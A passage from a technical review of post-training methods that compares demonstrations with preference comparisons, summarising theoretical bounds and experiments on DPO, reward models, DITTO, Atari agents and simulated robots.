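where $C$ is a constant. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that an error counts only to the extent that the compared answers differed in that respect. With one comparison, they differ in only one way. If two drafts differ in firmness alone, the label says nothing about clarity, and the bound ignores any error in the weight on clarity.

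Because of the factor $\gamma$, the bound requires many more comparisons when rewards span a wide range. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 875, and raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies it by about 19 million. When one answer is far better than another, nearly every label favours it, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. The worse answer is preferred about once in 22,000 comparisons when the rewards differ by 10, and about once in 163,000 when they differ by 12. This is again a worst case, and comparing answers of similar quality should avoid much of this increase.

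A good estimate of the weights in this sense does not ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The problem is answers that the data hardly covers. Suppose a poor draft appears in only one comparison, and its true reward is 1 lower than its rival's. It still wins 27% of the time, and if it wins, its best-fitting reward may be as high as the model allows. A policy that picks the highest estimate will then choose that draft, and thousands of comparisons among other drafts won't correct the error.

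The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each answer by the low end of the range of rewards that the data supports. The resulting policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the comparisons cover the features of the best answers. The comparisons don't need to cover every bad answer, because pessimism steers the policy away from answers with little data. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting model as a rough version of pessimism. They also show that splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, gives estimates that converge, though fitting each ranking as a whole is more efficient with large samples.

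### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that learning from comparisons need not require more practice runs than learning from numerical rewards, even though comparisons contain less information. Their method keeps a list of every reward function consistent with the labels so far. When a reinforcement learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the method checks whether the functions on the list give it roughly the same reward. If they do, the method returns that reward without asking anyone. If they don't, a person compares the trajectory with a fixed baseline several times, and the method converts the win rate into a reward and removes the functions that don't fit the new labels.

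The algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with true rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in the rewards. The number of labels it needs depends on how complex the reward is and how accurate the policy has to be, but not on the number of practice runs. That number is small only if the rewards span a narrow range, because the bound on it is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into win rates. Under Bradley–Terry, $\alpha$, like $\gamma$, shrinks exponentially as the range grows.

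The method also has to know that curve in advance. Wang, Liu and Jin show that if the curve is unknown, comparisons may never identify the best policy. Error-free labels can cause the same problem. Suppose one policy always produces a middling run, and another produces the best run half the time and the worst run half the time. Error-free labels put the three runs in order but don't show whether the middling run's reward is above or below the average of the other two. People's mistakes help here, because their frequency shows how close two rewards are.

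### What the comparisons have to cover

DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model both start from a fixed set of comparisons, but Song and colleagues prove that the two methods need different kinds of coverage. They measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model that produced the compared answers.

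DPO needs global coverage, meaning that for every possible policy, the ratio of the policy's probability of an answer to the reference model's stays below a constant $C$. Since a policy could put all its probability on any one answer, the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ sequences of 1,000 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least $10^{5000}$. The loss bound is proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared error in the rewards, so it is useless when $C$ is that large.

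The proof that DPO can fail without global coverage uses three answers, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose the best policy gives those two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy whose implied rewards for both answers are just 0.05 too low gives them probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.24. The remaining 0.39 goes to the third answer, which appears in none of the comparisons. The ratio between the first two answers' probabilities is unchanged, so the DPO loss is the same for both policies.

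Reinforcement learning with a reward model samples from the current policy, so it would soon produce the third answer and incur a very large penalty for leaving the reference model. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. The comparisons therefore only need to cover policies within that distance, which they call local coverage. This requirement is weaker but can still be hard to meet. With $R'$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows a policy to make an answer more than $10^{17}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model.

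Sampling can help even without new labels. Song and colleagues added a penalty to DPO that they computed on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for ordinary DPO. The KL divergence was 49, compared with 69 for ordinary DPO. The method still did worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, so coverage probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

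### When a separate reward model should make no difference

Neither a reward model nor sampling adds human judgements to the comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, training through a reward model gives the same policy as training directly on the comparisons, however few there are and whatever they cover. The main condition is that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy does implicitly through its log-probabilities. Training must also find the exact optimum, and if there is a reference model, the policy must be able to represent the ideal solution. The equivalence doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' result on coverage, which assumes a limit on the reward model's scores that DPO's implicit rewards don't have.

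In practice, the two routes gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both. For one route, they ran DPO directly on the original comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The route with a reward model had a win rate against the reference summaries that was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data.

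Their preferred explanation is that judging a solution is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a few comparisons may be enough to find a good judge. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best according to some simple judge, while DPO searches among all policies.

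Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. When summaries were two words long, so that producing one was about as easy as judging it, the reward model added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when the score measured word overlap with a particular human summary, since a judge would have to know that summary and could then write it out. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked good summaries about as well as one the policy's size. These results fit the explanation well, although they come from a single kind of task. The theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough comparisons, but the experiments had too little data to show this.

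### Applying the theorems to large networks

The numerical bounds fail for large networks mainly because they count every policy that the network could represent. But training starts from a pretrained model and tends to find simple solutions first, so a larger network often needs no more data than a smaller one. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole reward model rather than just its last layer. Bradley–Terry assumes one consistent reward, but when many people supply the labels, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Developers also usually stop training well before it reaches the exact optimum that the theorems assume.

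The dependence on coverage is more likely to hold, and it is a reason to combine demonstrations with comparisons. In an earlier example, a model cited the right statute in only one draft in a million. A policy that always cites it makes the citation a million times as likely as the reference model does. If a few demonstrations raise the model's rate to one draft in ten, the ratio falls to ten, and new comparisons between its drafts will often include the citation. The demonstrations don't have to be perfect, because the comparisons can then show which drafts citing the statute are better.

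## Which works better on language models for the same number of labels?

With fewer than about 1,000 labels, demonstrations have worked better than comparisons for models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions. With several thousand, the best results usually came from collecting some demonstrations and using most of the labels for comparisons. However, there is little evidence for very small numbers of labels. DITTO, the best-known success with a handful of demonstrations, did more than imitate them, and the finding that it outperformed 500 comparisons is based on one person's labels.

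### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Raghavendra and colleagues used over 1,000 training runs to test how a developer should divide a budget of 100 to 20,000 labels between demonstrations and comparisons. They tried five splits, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the labels. Each run used SFT on the demonstrations, then DPO on the comparisons. They mainly trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. As a check, they also trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the same families.

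The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference texts, and the other two tasks were scored on standard benchmarks. Within each task, the demonstrations and comparisons either all came from people or all came from machines. No prompt was used for both a demonstration and a comparison, because reusing prompts had given worse results in early trials.

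Below about 1,000 labels, demonstrations alone did best. With more labels, splits with a larger share of comparisons did better, and the split could matter more than the amount of data. In summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 labels with 25% demonstrations (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did as well as 20,000 labels with 75% demonstrations (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons).

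The results were similar when the researchers replaced DPO with KTO, another method that trains the policy on preference data without a reward model. Jeon and colleagues' simulated learners also did best with demonstrations early and comparisons later, although those learners were inferring a reward in a maze. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

### The cold start

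Training on comparisons alone worked poorly. Applying DPO directly to the smaller base models produced little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model got better at summarising and following instructions once it had enough comparisons, but it made only modest progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

With a budget of 10,000 labels, replacing 1,000 comparisons with demonstrations improved results on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, by 15 to 20%. Even 100 demonstrations helped. In instruction following, the benefit grew more gradually with the number of demonstrations.

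In one test problem, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs 33 dollars and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost 104 dollars. The base model answered 200 dollars without showing any working. After training on 10,000 comparisons alone, it wrote numbered steps that made no sense and ended by repeating the same wrong equation five times. After training on 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got the answer right.

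Answer lengths on 50 test problems fit this example. Answers averaged 289 characters before training, 568 after training on comparisons alone, and 446 after 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons. The training solutions averaged 457. The demonstrations had established the format, so the comparisons could improve the reasoning. Raghavendra, in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, gives this as the reason later training needs fewer samples when it starts from a model that has been through SFT.

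Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that 10,000 comparisons can't establish the format because DPO penalises moving away from the reference model. A base model often answers a maths problem in a few words, so step-by-step working is a large departure. When they tested this by lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, maths performance improved only slightly, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

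The DPO loss may be another cause. Both answers in each maths pair came from a Llama model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, so both were likely to use the step-by-step format. Whatever the two answers share largely cancels out of a DPO update, whereas SFT teaches the format directly. GPT-4o scored the answers partly on their format, so some pairs must have favoured the step-by-step format, but they taught it much less directly than SFT does.

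The source of these answers also complicates the experiment. A developer with no demonstrations couldn't have produced the pairs, so the comparisons-only runs had indirect help from 1,000 demonstrations that the budget didn't count. But the answers were much more like those of a model after SFT than those of a base model, which favoured doing SFT first. Letting the base model write its own pairs would remove both problems, but if it often answers without showing any working, a judge would find little difference between the answers in many pairs.

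### When the two kinds of label have different prices

Equal numbers of labels cost the same only if a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore simulated a range of prices, from a demonstration costing a fifth as much as a comparison to one costing ten times as much. If a demonstration costs twice as much, the money for 5,000 demonstrations could instead buy 1,250 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons.

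At most of these prices, starting with some demonstrations and spending the rest of the budget on comparisons still worked best. Demonstrations alone were better when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons. Demonstrations can cost almost nothing if they already exist. For example, a law firm could use old letters it has on file, but would have to pay someone to compare drafts.

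### How much the exact split matters

In 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to three model families, with up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 labels. They tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as well as DPO. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt (four in this study) and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. The rewards came from automatic checks or a reward model, so the GRPO results concern scored answers rather than human comparisons.

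They looked for every split that scored close to the best, rather than a single best split. With a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable range covered 55 to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the Qwen model with 7 billion. Results with GRPO were similar but fluctuated more.

A tolerance of 10% is generous. If the best split solves 80% of the problems, one that solves 72% also counts as near-optimal, and those eight points could be most of what the comparisons add. The range of near-optimal splits can also be wide because training has little effect. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 after it, so there was little room for one split to beat another, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

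With a tolerance of 5%, the choice of split mattered more. An even split fell outside the acceptable range 40 to 80% of the time in three settings where they tested it. They recommend trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family, with the full budget, and taking the middle of the acceptable range. The split chosen this way also met the 5% tolerance on larger models in 94% of cases. The procedure saves computation but not labels, since the small model needs the same data.

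The range of acceptable splits generally widened as models grew, partly because the researchers set the margin at ten per cent of the score, which is a bigger margin when scores are higher. When they used the same absolute margin for every model size, only one split was acceptable for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in mathematics. So a larger model doesn't necessarily make the split less important.

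The range also widened as demonstrations became more expensive than comparisons. Wang and colleagues left the comparisons-only split out of these price tests because it had consistently done worse than the others. Its weaker results support the earlier finding about the cold start.

### Budgets below 5,000

Wang and colleagues leave budgets below 5,000 labels out of their main analysis because the results were too noisy. The ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next, especially for instruction following with Llama and mathematics with Qwen 2.5. When they included budgets from 1,000 labels up, the main trends were still visible but less clear. They cite Raghavendra and colleagues for the claim that demonstrations alone are best at around 1,000 labels.

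Someone with 200 labels is therefore relying mainly on one study, and the closest follow-up found unstable rankings in that range. A lead of a few points at 500 labels could easily be chance. Raghavendra and colleagues tested six models on four tasks with five splits, or 120 combinations. They did about 1,000 runs, roughly eight per combination, and probably used most of those to cover different budgets, which left few for repeats. Still, demonstrations led at small budgets across several tasks and two model families, which is less likely to be chance than any single result.

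The training settings may also have contributed to the gap. Raghavendra and colleagues list the same settings for every budget, with two passes over the data in batches of 16, which gives only about 13 updates at 100 labels. The learning rate for DPO was also a tenth of that for SFT. A developer with 100 comparisons could make more passes or use a higher learning rate, but these experiments don't show whether that would close the gap.

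Both studies also trained models on examples much like the test questions. If the task differed from the training data, the best split might change. Many developers with very few labels would also start from a model that already follows instructions, so the cold start should be less of a problem for them.

### Making comparisons from a few demonstrations

DITTO, the method of Shaikh and colleagues, starts from such a model. It first applies SFT to the demonstrations and stops before the model memorises them. The model then writes ten answers to each demonstration's prompt, and DITTO assumes that the demonstration is better than all ten. After ten DPO updates on these comparisons, the model writes new answers and the process repeats. The reference model remains a fixed copy of the policy after SFT.

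About 70% of the comparisons in each batch pair a demonstration with one of the latest answers, and another 20% pair a demonstration with an older answer. The last 10% pair a newer answer with an older one, on the assumption that the policy is improving. With seven demonstrations, each round produces 70 new answers without further human work. Some of the assumed labels will be wrong, because a model's answer can be better than a hasty demonstration, but the method only needs the ranking to hold on average.

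Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts, and the other ten had written news articles. For each author, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on seven texts. GPT-4 then compared pairs of new texts from different methods and picked the one closer to the author's own writing. The table shows how often each method won against the others, and the results of a user study with human judges.

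| Method | Students | News writers | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Plain SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 without demonstrations | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

DITTO's win rate averaged 11.7 percentage points higher than plain SFT's across the two groups of authors, but the lead was uneven. Two of the ten students account for more than half of the lead in their group, because SFT won only 18% and 28% of its contests for them. For another student, SFT won more often than DITTO, 86% against 79%. So copying seven texts can work very well or fail badly, and these win rates don't show how to predict which.

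For the user study, the researchers recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students with prompting experience. Each provided four emails, two for each of two tasks, and could edit a GPT-4 draft instead of writing from scratch. The participants then made 320 blind comparisons between emails that the different methods had written for two new tasks. DITTO won 88 of its 128 comparisons and SFT won 71 of its 128, although participants compared the two directly only 32 times. GPT-4 with prompts that the participants had written and refined won 60.

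The researchers also removed parts of DITTO to see which ones mattered, using the student authors:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between newer and older answers | 68.1% |
| No comparisons between demonstrations and older answers | 63.6% |
| All model answers written before DPO begins | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated each round | 45.8% |

Fresh answers and a fixed reference model therefore mattered most. Three demonstrations gave a 12% improvement over one, but seven gave only 15%. Ten model answers per demonstration gave a 21% improvement over two, and the benefit levelled off beyond ten. Results got worse after more than six rounds, probably because the model was overfitting.

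DITTO also depends on what the model can already do. When Shaikh and colleagues applied plain SFT to a base version of Mistral instead, it won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO. They suggest that a handful of demonstrations is not enough to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

The DITTO paper also tests demonstrations against hand-labelled pairs. One author wrote four emails, labelled 500 pairs of the model's drafts, and used both to train the same Mistral model. When the drafts came from the original model, DPO on all 500 pairs brought no improvement relative to DITTO. When they came from a model already trained with SFT on the four emails, more labels helped, but 500 were not enough to match DITTO.

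The emails help explain the first failure. They were joking messages to colleagues about an ice cream outing and short notes about a cancelled seminar. One spelled ice cream "EYE SCREAM". A model trained to be polite and helpful would hardly ever write that, so choosing the better of two polite drafts does little to teach it to. This is the same coverage problem as with the statute that appears in one draft in a million.

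In the other trial, by contrast, the DPO model had learned from the same four emails as DITTO and had 500 human labels as well, yet it did worse. The demonstrations alone can't explain this, so the difference must lie in how each method used them. DITTO kept the emails in training as the preferred answers and kept replacing the answers it compared them with, whereas the DPO model then learned from a fixed set of its own drafts.

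So the result doesn't show that imitating four demonstrations is better than learning from 500 comparisons. The trial with the fine-tuned model began, in effect, with plain SFT on the four emails, and DITTO did better than that too. Each win rate also came from only 20 pairs of outputs, so an observed rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 28 to 72%. The trial used one labeller, one model and one unusual style of writing, so it supports the modest conclusion that a few examples can replace many comparisons when a person wants something the model rarely produces.

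Later work has mostly compared DITTO with prompting. *HyPerAlign* (2025) prompts a model with written hypotheses about an author and compares its answers with DITTO's for ten student authors from the same collection. Averaged over the authors, the prompted answers beat DITTO's 49% of the time with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, 58% with Mistral 7B and 79% with one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. For one author, they won under 4% of the time with the Llama model but 86% with a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) also avoids training and uses the same two collections of authors.

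With a strong enough model, describing a person's style in a prompt may work better than training on a few examples of it. But this doesn't test how demonstrations compare with hand-labelled pairs.

### When DPO is close to imitation

DITTO's main ingredient is a fixed demonstration paired with a fresh answer from the policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that DPO on such pairs is nearly the same as SFT. Early in training, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the update raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts. But if the rejected answers are fresh samples from the policy, lowering them has no effect on average, because

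$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Lowering one sampled answer shifts probability to the others, and over many samples these shifts cancel, because the probabilities always sum to one. What remains is the SFT update on the preferred answers, plus a small correction because the weights don't stay at exactly one half. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient is approximately

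$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right].$$

The paper tests this prediction with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project that had already been through SFT. The researchers trained the model on the best available answers to 4,603 prompts from one dataset and 41,633 from another, using either SFT or DPO with fresh rejected answers. Across five benchmarks and both datasets, the two methods' scores never differed by more than 1.8 points, and DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons.

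Adding the model's own answers as losers made almost no difference with thousands of good answers, yet DITTO led SFT by nearly 12 points with only seven. The KL penalty may explain this. A model can easily memorise seven texts, so keeping it near its starting point helps more than it would with 40,000. The ablations are consistent with this explanation, since updating the reference model, which lets the model move further from its starting point, did more damage than any other change. But DITTO also differs from the theorem's setting in other ways, such as its use of older answers, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

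### Whether the preferred or the rejected answer matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also varies the quality of the preferred and rejected answers separately. Each prompt had five answers of different quality, as scored by a reward model. The researchers measured the results partly with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational answers on which the starting model scored 12.7.

On the larger dataset, when the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answer from second-worst to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was always the best one, changing the rejected answer from worst to second-best lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. In a separate test with identical preferred answers, widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

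A developer who can collect only a few pairs should therefore put more effort into finding a good answer than into finding a bad one to pair with it. The rejected answer can still strongly influence the update. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss depends on logarithms, so halving a rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as doubling a preferred answer's from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the change in probability is only a tenth as large.

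Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that comparisons between poor answers can still be useful. They took a public set of comparisons and removed the answers from any model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by DPO on the pairs, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks.

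| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the preferred answers made both models worse because it taught them to imitate weaker models. DPO used the same answers but also learned from how they differed from worse ones, which made both models slightly better.

Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler experiment in which more bold headings counted as better. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs indicated that more headings were better but gave no target number. Demonstrations with nine headings do provide a target, although SFT on those also overshot,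 to an average of 24.6.

The benefit of weak pairs also appeared at full scale. Geng and colleagues retrained the same Tülu 3 starting model on pairs in which an answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model always counted as better than one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and nobody judged the individual answers. The result matched the original Tülu 3 model on 11 benchmarks, although the original had learned from much stronger models and from GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. This method saves labels but not prompts, since the original data covered 271,000 prompts.

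Geng and colleagues conclude that once the preferred answers are about as good as the model's own, the size of the gap between preferred and rejected answers matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to contradict this by finding that the quality of the preferred answer matters most, but some of its preferred answers were far better than the starting model's own, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by up to 24 points. With the weak pairs that Geng and colleagues used, the two Llama models gained only 3.7 and 1.4 points on that benchmark. The starting models differ, so these gains aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest a fairly clear choice. If a developer can get answers better than the policy's own, copying them offers the larger gain. If not, plain imitation is likely to make the policy worse, while comparisons can still improve it.

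## Which works better for robots and game-playing agents?

For robots and game-playing agents, learning from comparisons has usually worked better than plain imitation when the learner could practise in a simulator and had several hundred labels or more. With only 50 comparisons and no practice, several preference methods did worse than behaviour cloning. A single demonstration can be enough to train a very good policy, but in the best-known cases the learner used it to guide practice rather than just copying it.

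### Continuous actions, unfamiliar states and simulators

A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so it can reproduce a demonstrated token exactly. A robot's action is usually a set of numbers, such as the speed of each joint, and people rarely demonstrate exactly the right ones. Suppose the best steering angle at some moment is 10 degrees and the demonstrator steers at 12. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to output 12, and a flexible network may learn to choose 12 almost every time it is in that situation.

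A comparison between two actions, by contrast, rules out too little. Suppose a person prefers 12 degrees to 20, and the policy samples its action from a bell curve of fixed width. The policy makes 12 more likely than 20 whenever the curve's centre is below 16, so a centre at −90 degrees satisfies the preference as well as one at 10.

In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of training on four simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher correcting the robot as it worked. When the corrections were accurate, a flexible network that copied them averaged a 96% success rate. Another flexible network, which learned only that the teacher's action was better than the robot's, succeeded 44% of the time on one task and never on the other three. After the researchers added random errors to the corrections, the copying network's average fell to 34%,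 and the other network's success rate on the one task it had sometimes completed fell to 16%.

The researchers' own method, CLIC, uses each correction to define a region of acceptable actions. If the robot steers at 20 degrees and the teacher at 12, the region might run from 8 to 16. One version averaged 97% with accurate corrections and over 90% with noisy ones. Pairwise training was also much less of a problem for a simple bell-curve policy, which averaged about 83% when trained on several pairs from each accurate correction.

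Robots also reach states that the demonstrator never visited, where small errors can compound. A simulator helps because the policy can make mistakes there with little harm and learn from them. Most of the experiments below used a simulator, and their results depend heavily on how much practice the policy had.

### Comparisons with plenty of practice

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to backflip and also tested their method on eight standard simulated robotics tasks, hiding the known reward from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons that software generated from the true reward, it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on that reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success.

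The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons per Atari game, with more mixed results. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. They estimated that an Atari run cost about 25 dollars for computing and 36 dollars for labour at the US minimum wage.

The timing of the labels mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting labels throughout training lets people mark down such behaviour when it appears.

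These experiments compared preference-based training with reinforcement learning on the true reward. They show that a few hundred comparisons can be enough, but they did not include imitation, so they don't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations.

### Adding demonstrations in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared imitation, comparisons and a combination of the two on nine games. An expert game tester recorded a few episodes of each game. In the combined method, the policy first imitated these episodes, then practised against a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. The runs used 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons, and in most runs software labelled them using the game's score. Each policy practised for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play.

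Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. An untrained policy hardly ever does this, so a judge comparing its clips has little reason to prefer one over another. In Qbert, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

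Ibarz and colleagues found that using only a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, significantly improved results in the games where demonstrations mattered. Half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them.

Neither kind of data always helped. In the racing game Enduro, the demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played rather poorly. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation greatly lowered performance unless the software also generated extra comparisons that ranked clips from the demonstrations above clips from the early policy. In Breakout, these extra comparisons lowered performance because the expert never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks. DITTO similarly assumes that a writer's own texts are better than the model's.

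Human labels were clearly worse than software labels in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death. Labellers also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in promising directions, but this often trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. The demonstrations guided exploration more reliably.

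### Learning from ranked failures

A policy that copies poor demonstrations will usually be poor too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed that the same demonstrations can produce a much better policy if someone ranks them. Their method, T-REX, has four steps:

1. A person ranks the trajectories from worst to best.
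2. The software picks two of them at random and cuts a short clip from each. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as better, without anyone watching the clips.
3. A reward model predicts a reward for every moment in each clip and adds them up. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the total for the better clip above the total for the other.
4. A policy practises in the simulator to maximise the predicted reward.

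The second step lets the method train a network on very few trajectories. Nine trajectories of 1,000 steps each make only 36 pairs, but they contain more than 30 million pairs of 50-step clips. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good run can include a bad stretch. The clips add no human judgement beyond the original ranking, which holds at most 18.5 bits, but they expose the network to many different situations.

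Brown and colleagues took demonstrations for three simulated robots from an agent in the early stages of learning to run. They recorded 100 attempts as it improved and kept only the worst, as few as nine in the hardest test. Software ranked these by their true reward, and they trained the reward model on 5,000 random pairs of clips. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, the final policy often scored more than double the best demonstration. It also beat a form of behaviour cloning that copied only that demonstration.

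T-REX can outperform its demonstrations because their ranking shows a direction of improvement. If faster runs rank higher, the reward model can learn to reward speed, and the policy can learn to run faster than any demonstration. This works only if the trend continues beyond the data. It does for robots meant to run as fast as possible, but a car trained on slow drives ranked by speed would learn to drive dangerously fast.

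The ranking can be imperfect. T-REX still worked when the researchers added substantial errors to the ranking. It also worked when they assumed that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, which requires no judge.

### One demonstration as a set of starting points

T-REX needs at least two trajectories to compare. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) used one recording of a person playing to solve the game, which learning from comparisons alone had failed to do. They had the agent start practising from different points in the recording rather than training it to copy the person's moves.

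A game emulator can save and restore any moment of play, so the agent could start near the end of the demonstration. From there it used reinforcement learning to improve its game score. Once it matched or beat the person's score from that point in at least a fifth of its attempts, the software moved the starting point slightly earlier. Eventually the agent could play from the beginning, and it scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration.

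To see why this helps, suppose a reward requires ten correct moves in a row, and an untrained agent makes each correct move one time in ten. If it starts from the beginning, it succeeds about once in 10 billion attempts. If it starts one move from the reward, it succeeds about once in ten. After learning that move, it can start two moves away and again needs about ten attempts to find the missing one. The whole sequence then takes about 100 attempts, plus whatever the agent needs to learn each move reliably.

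The demonstration solved the exploration problem, and the agent learned the rest from the score. The method needs a known reward and a simulator that can return to an exact state, so it doesn't transfer easily to a physical robot.

### Practising to match one expert trajectory

When no reward is known, a learner can build one from the demonstration. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) trains a reward model to rank an expert's trajectory above the policy's latest attempts, and trains the policy to increase its predicted reward. Training alternates between the two, so the reward stays current as the policy changes. The aim is still to imitate the expert, but the policy also learns from the results of its own actions.

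Sikchi and colleagues gave the learner one expert trajectory for each of five simulated robots. The trajectory recorded how the robot moved but not the commands that moved it. After two million steps of practice, the two versions of their method reached 87% to 101% of the expert's score. A version of behaviour cloning that first guessed the missing commands reached only 4% to 20%. Ordinary behaviour cloning is given the commands, so this gap probably overstates the advantage of practice.

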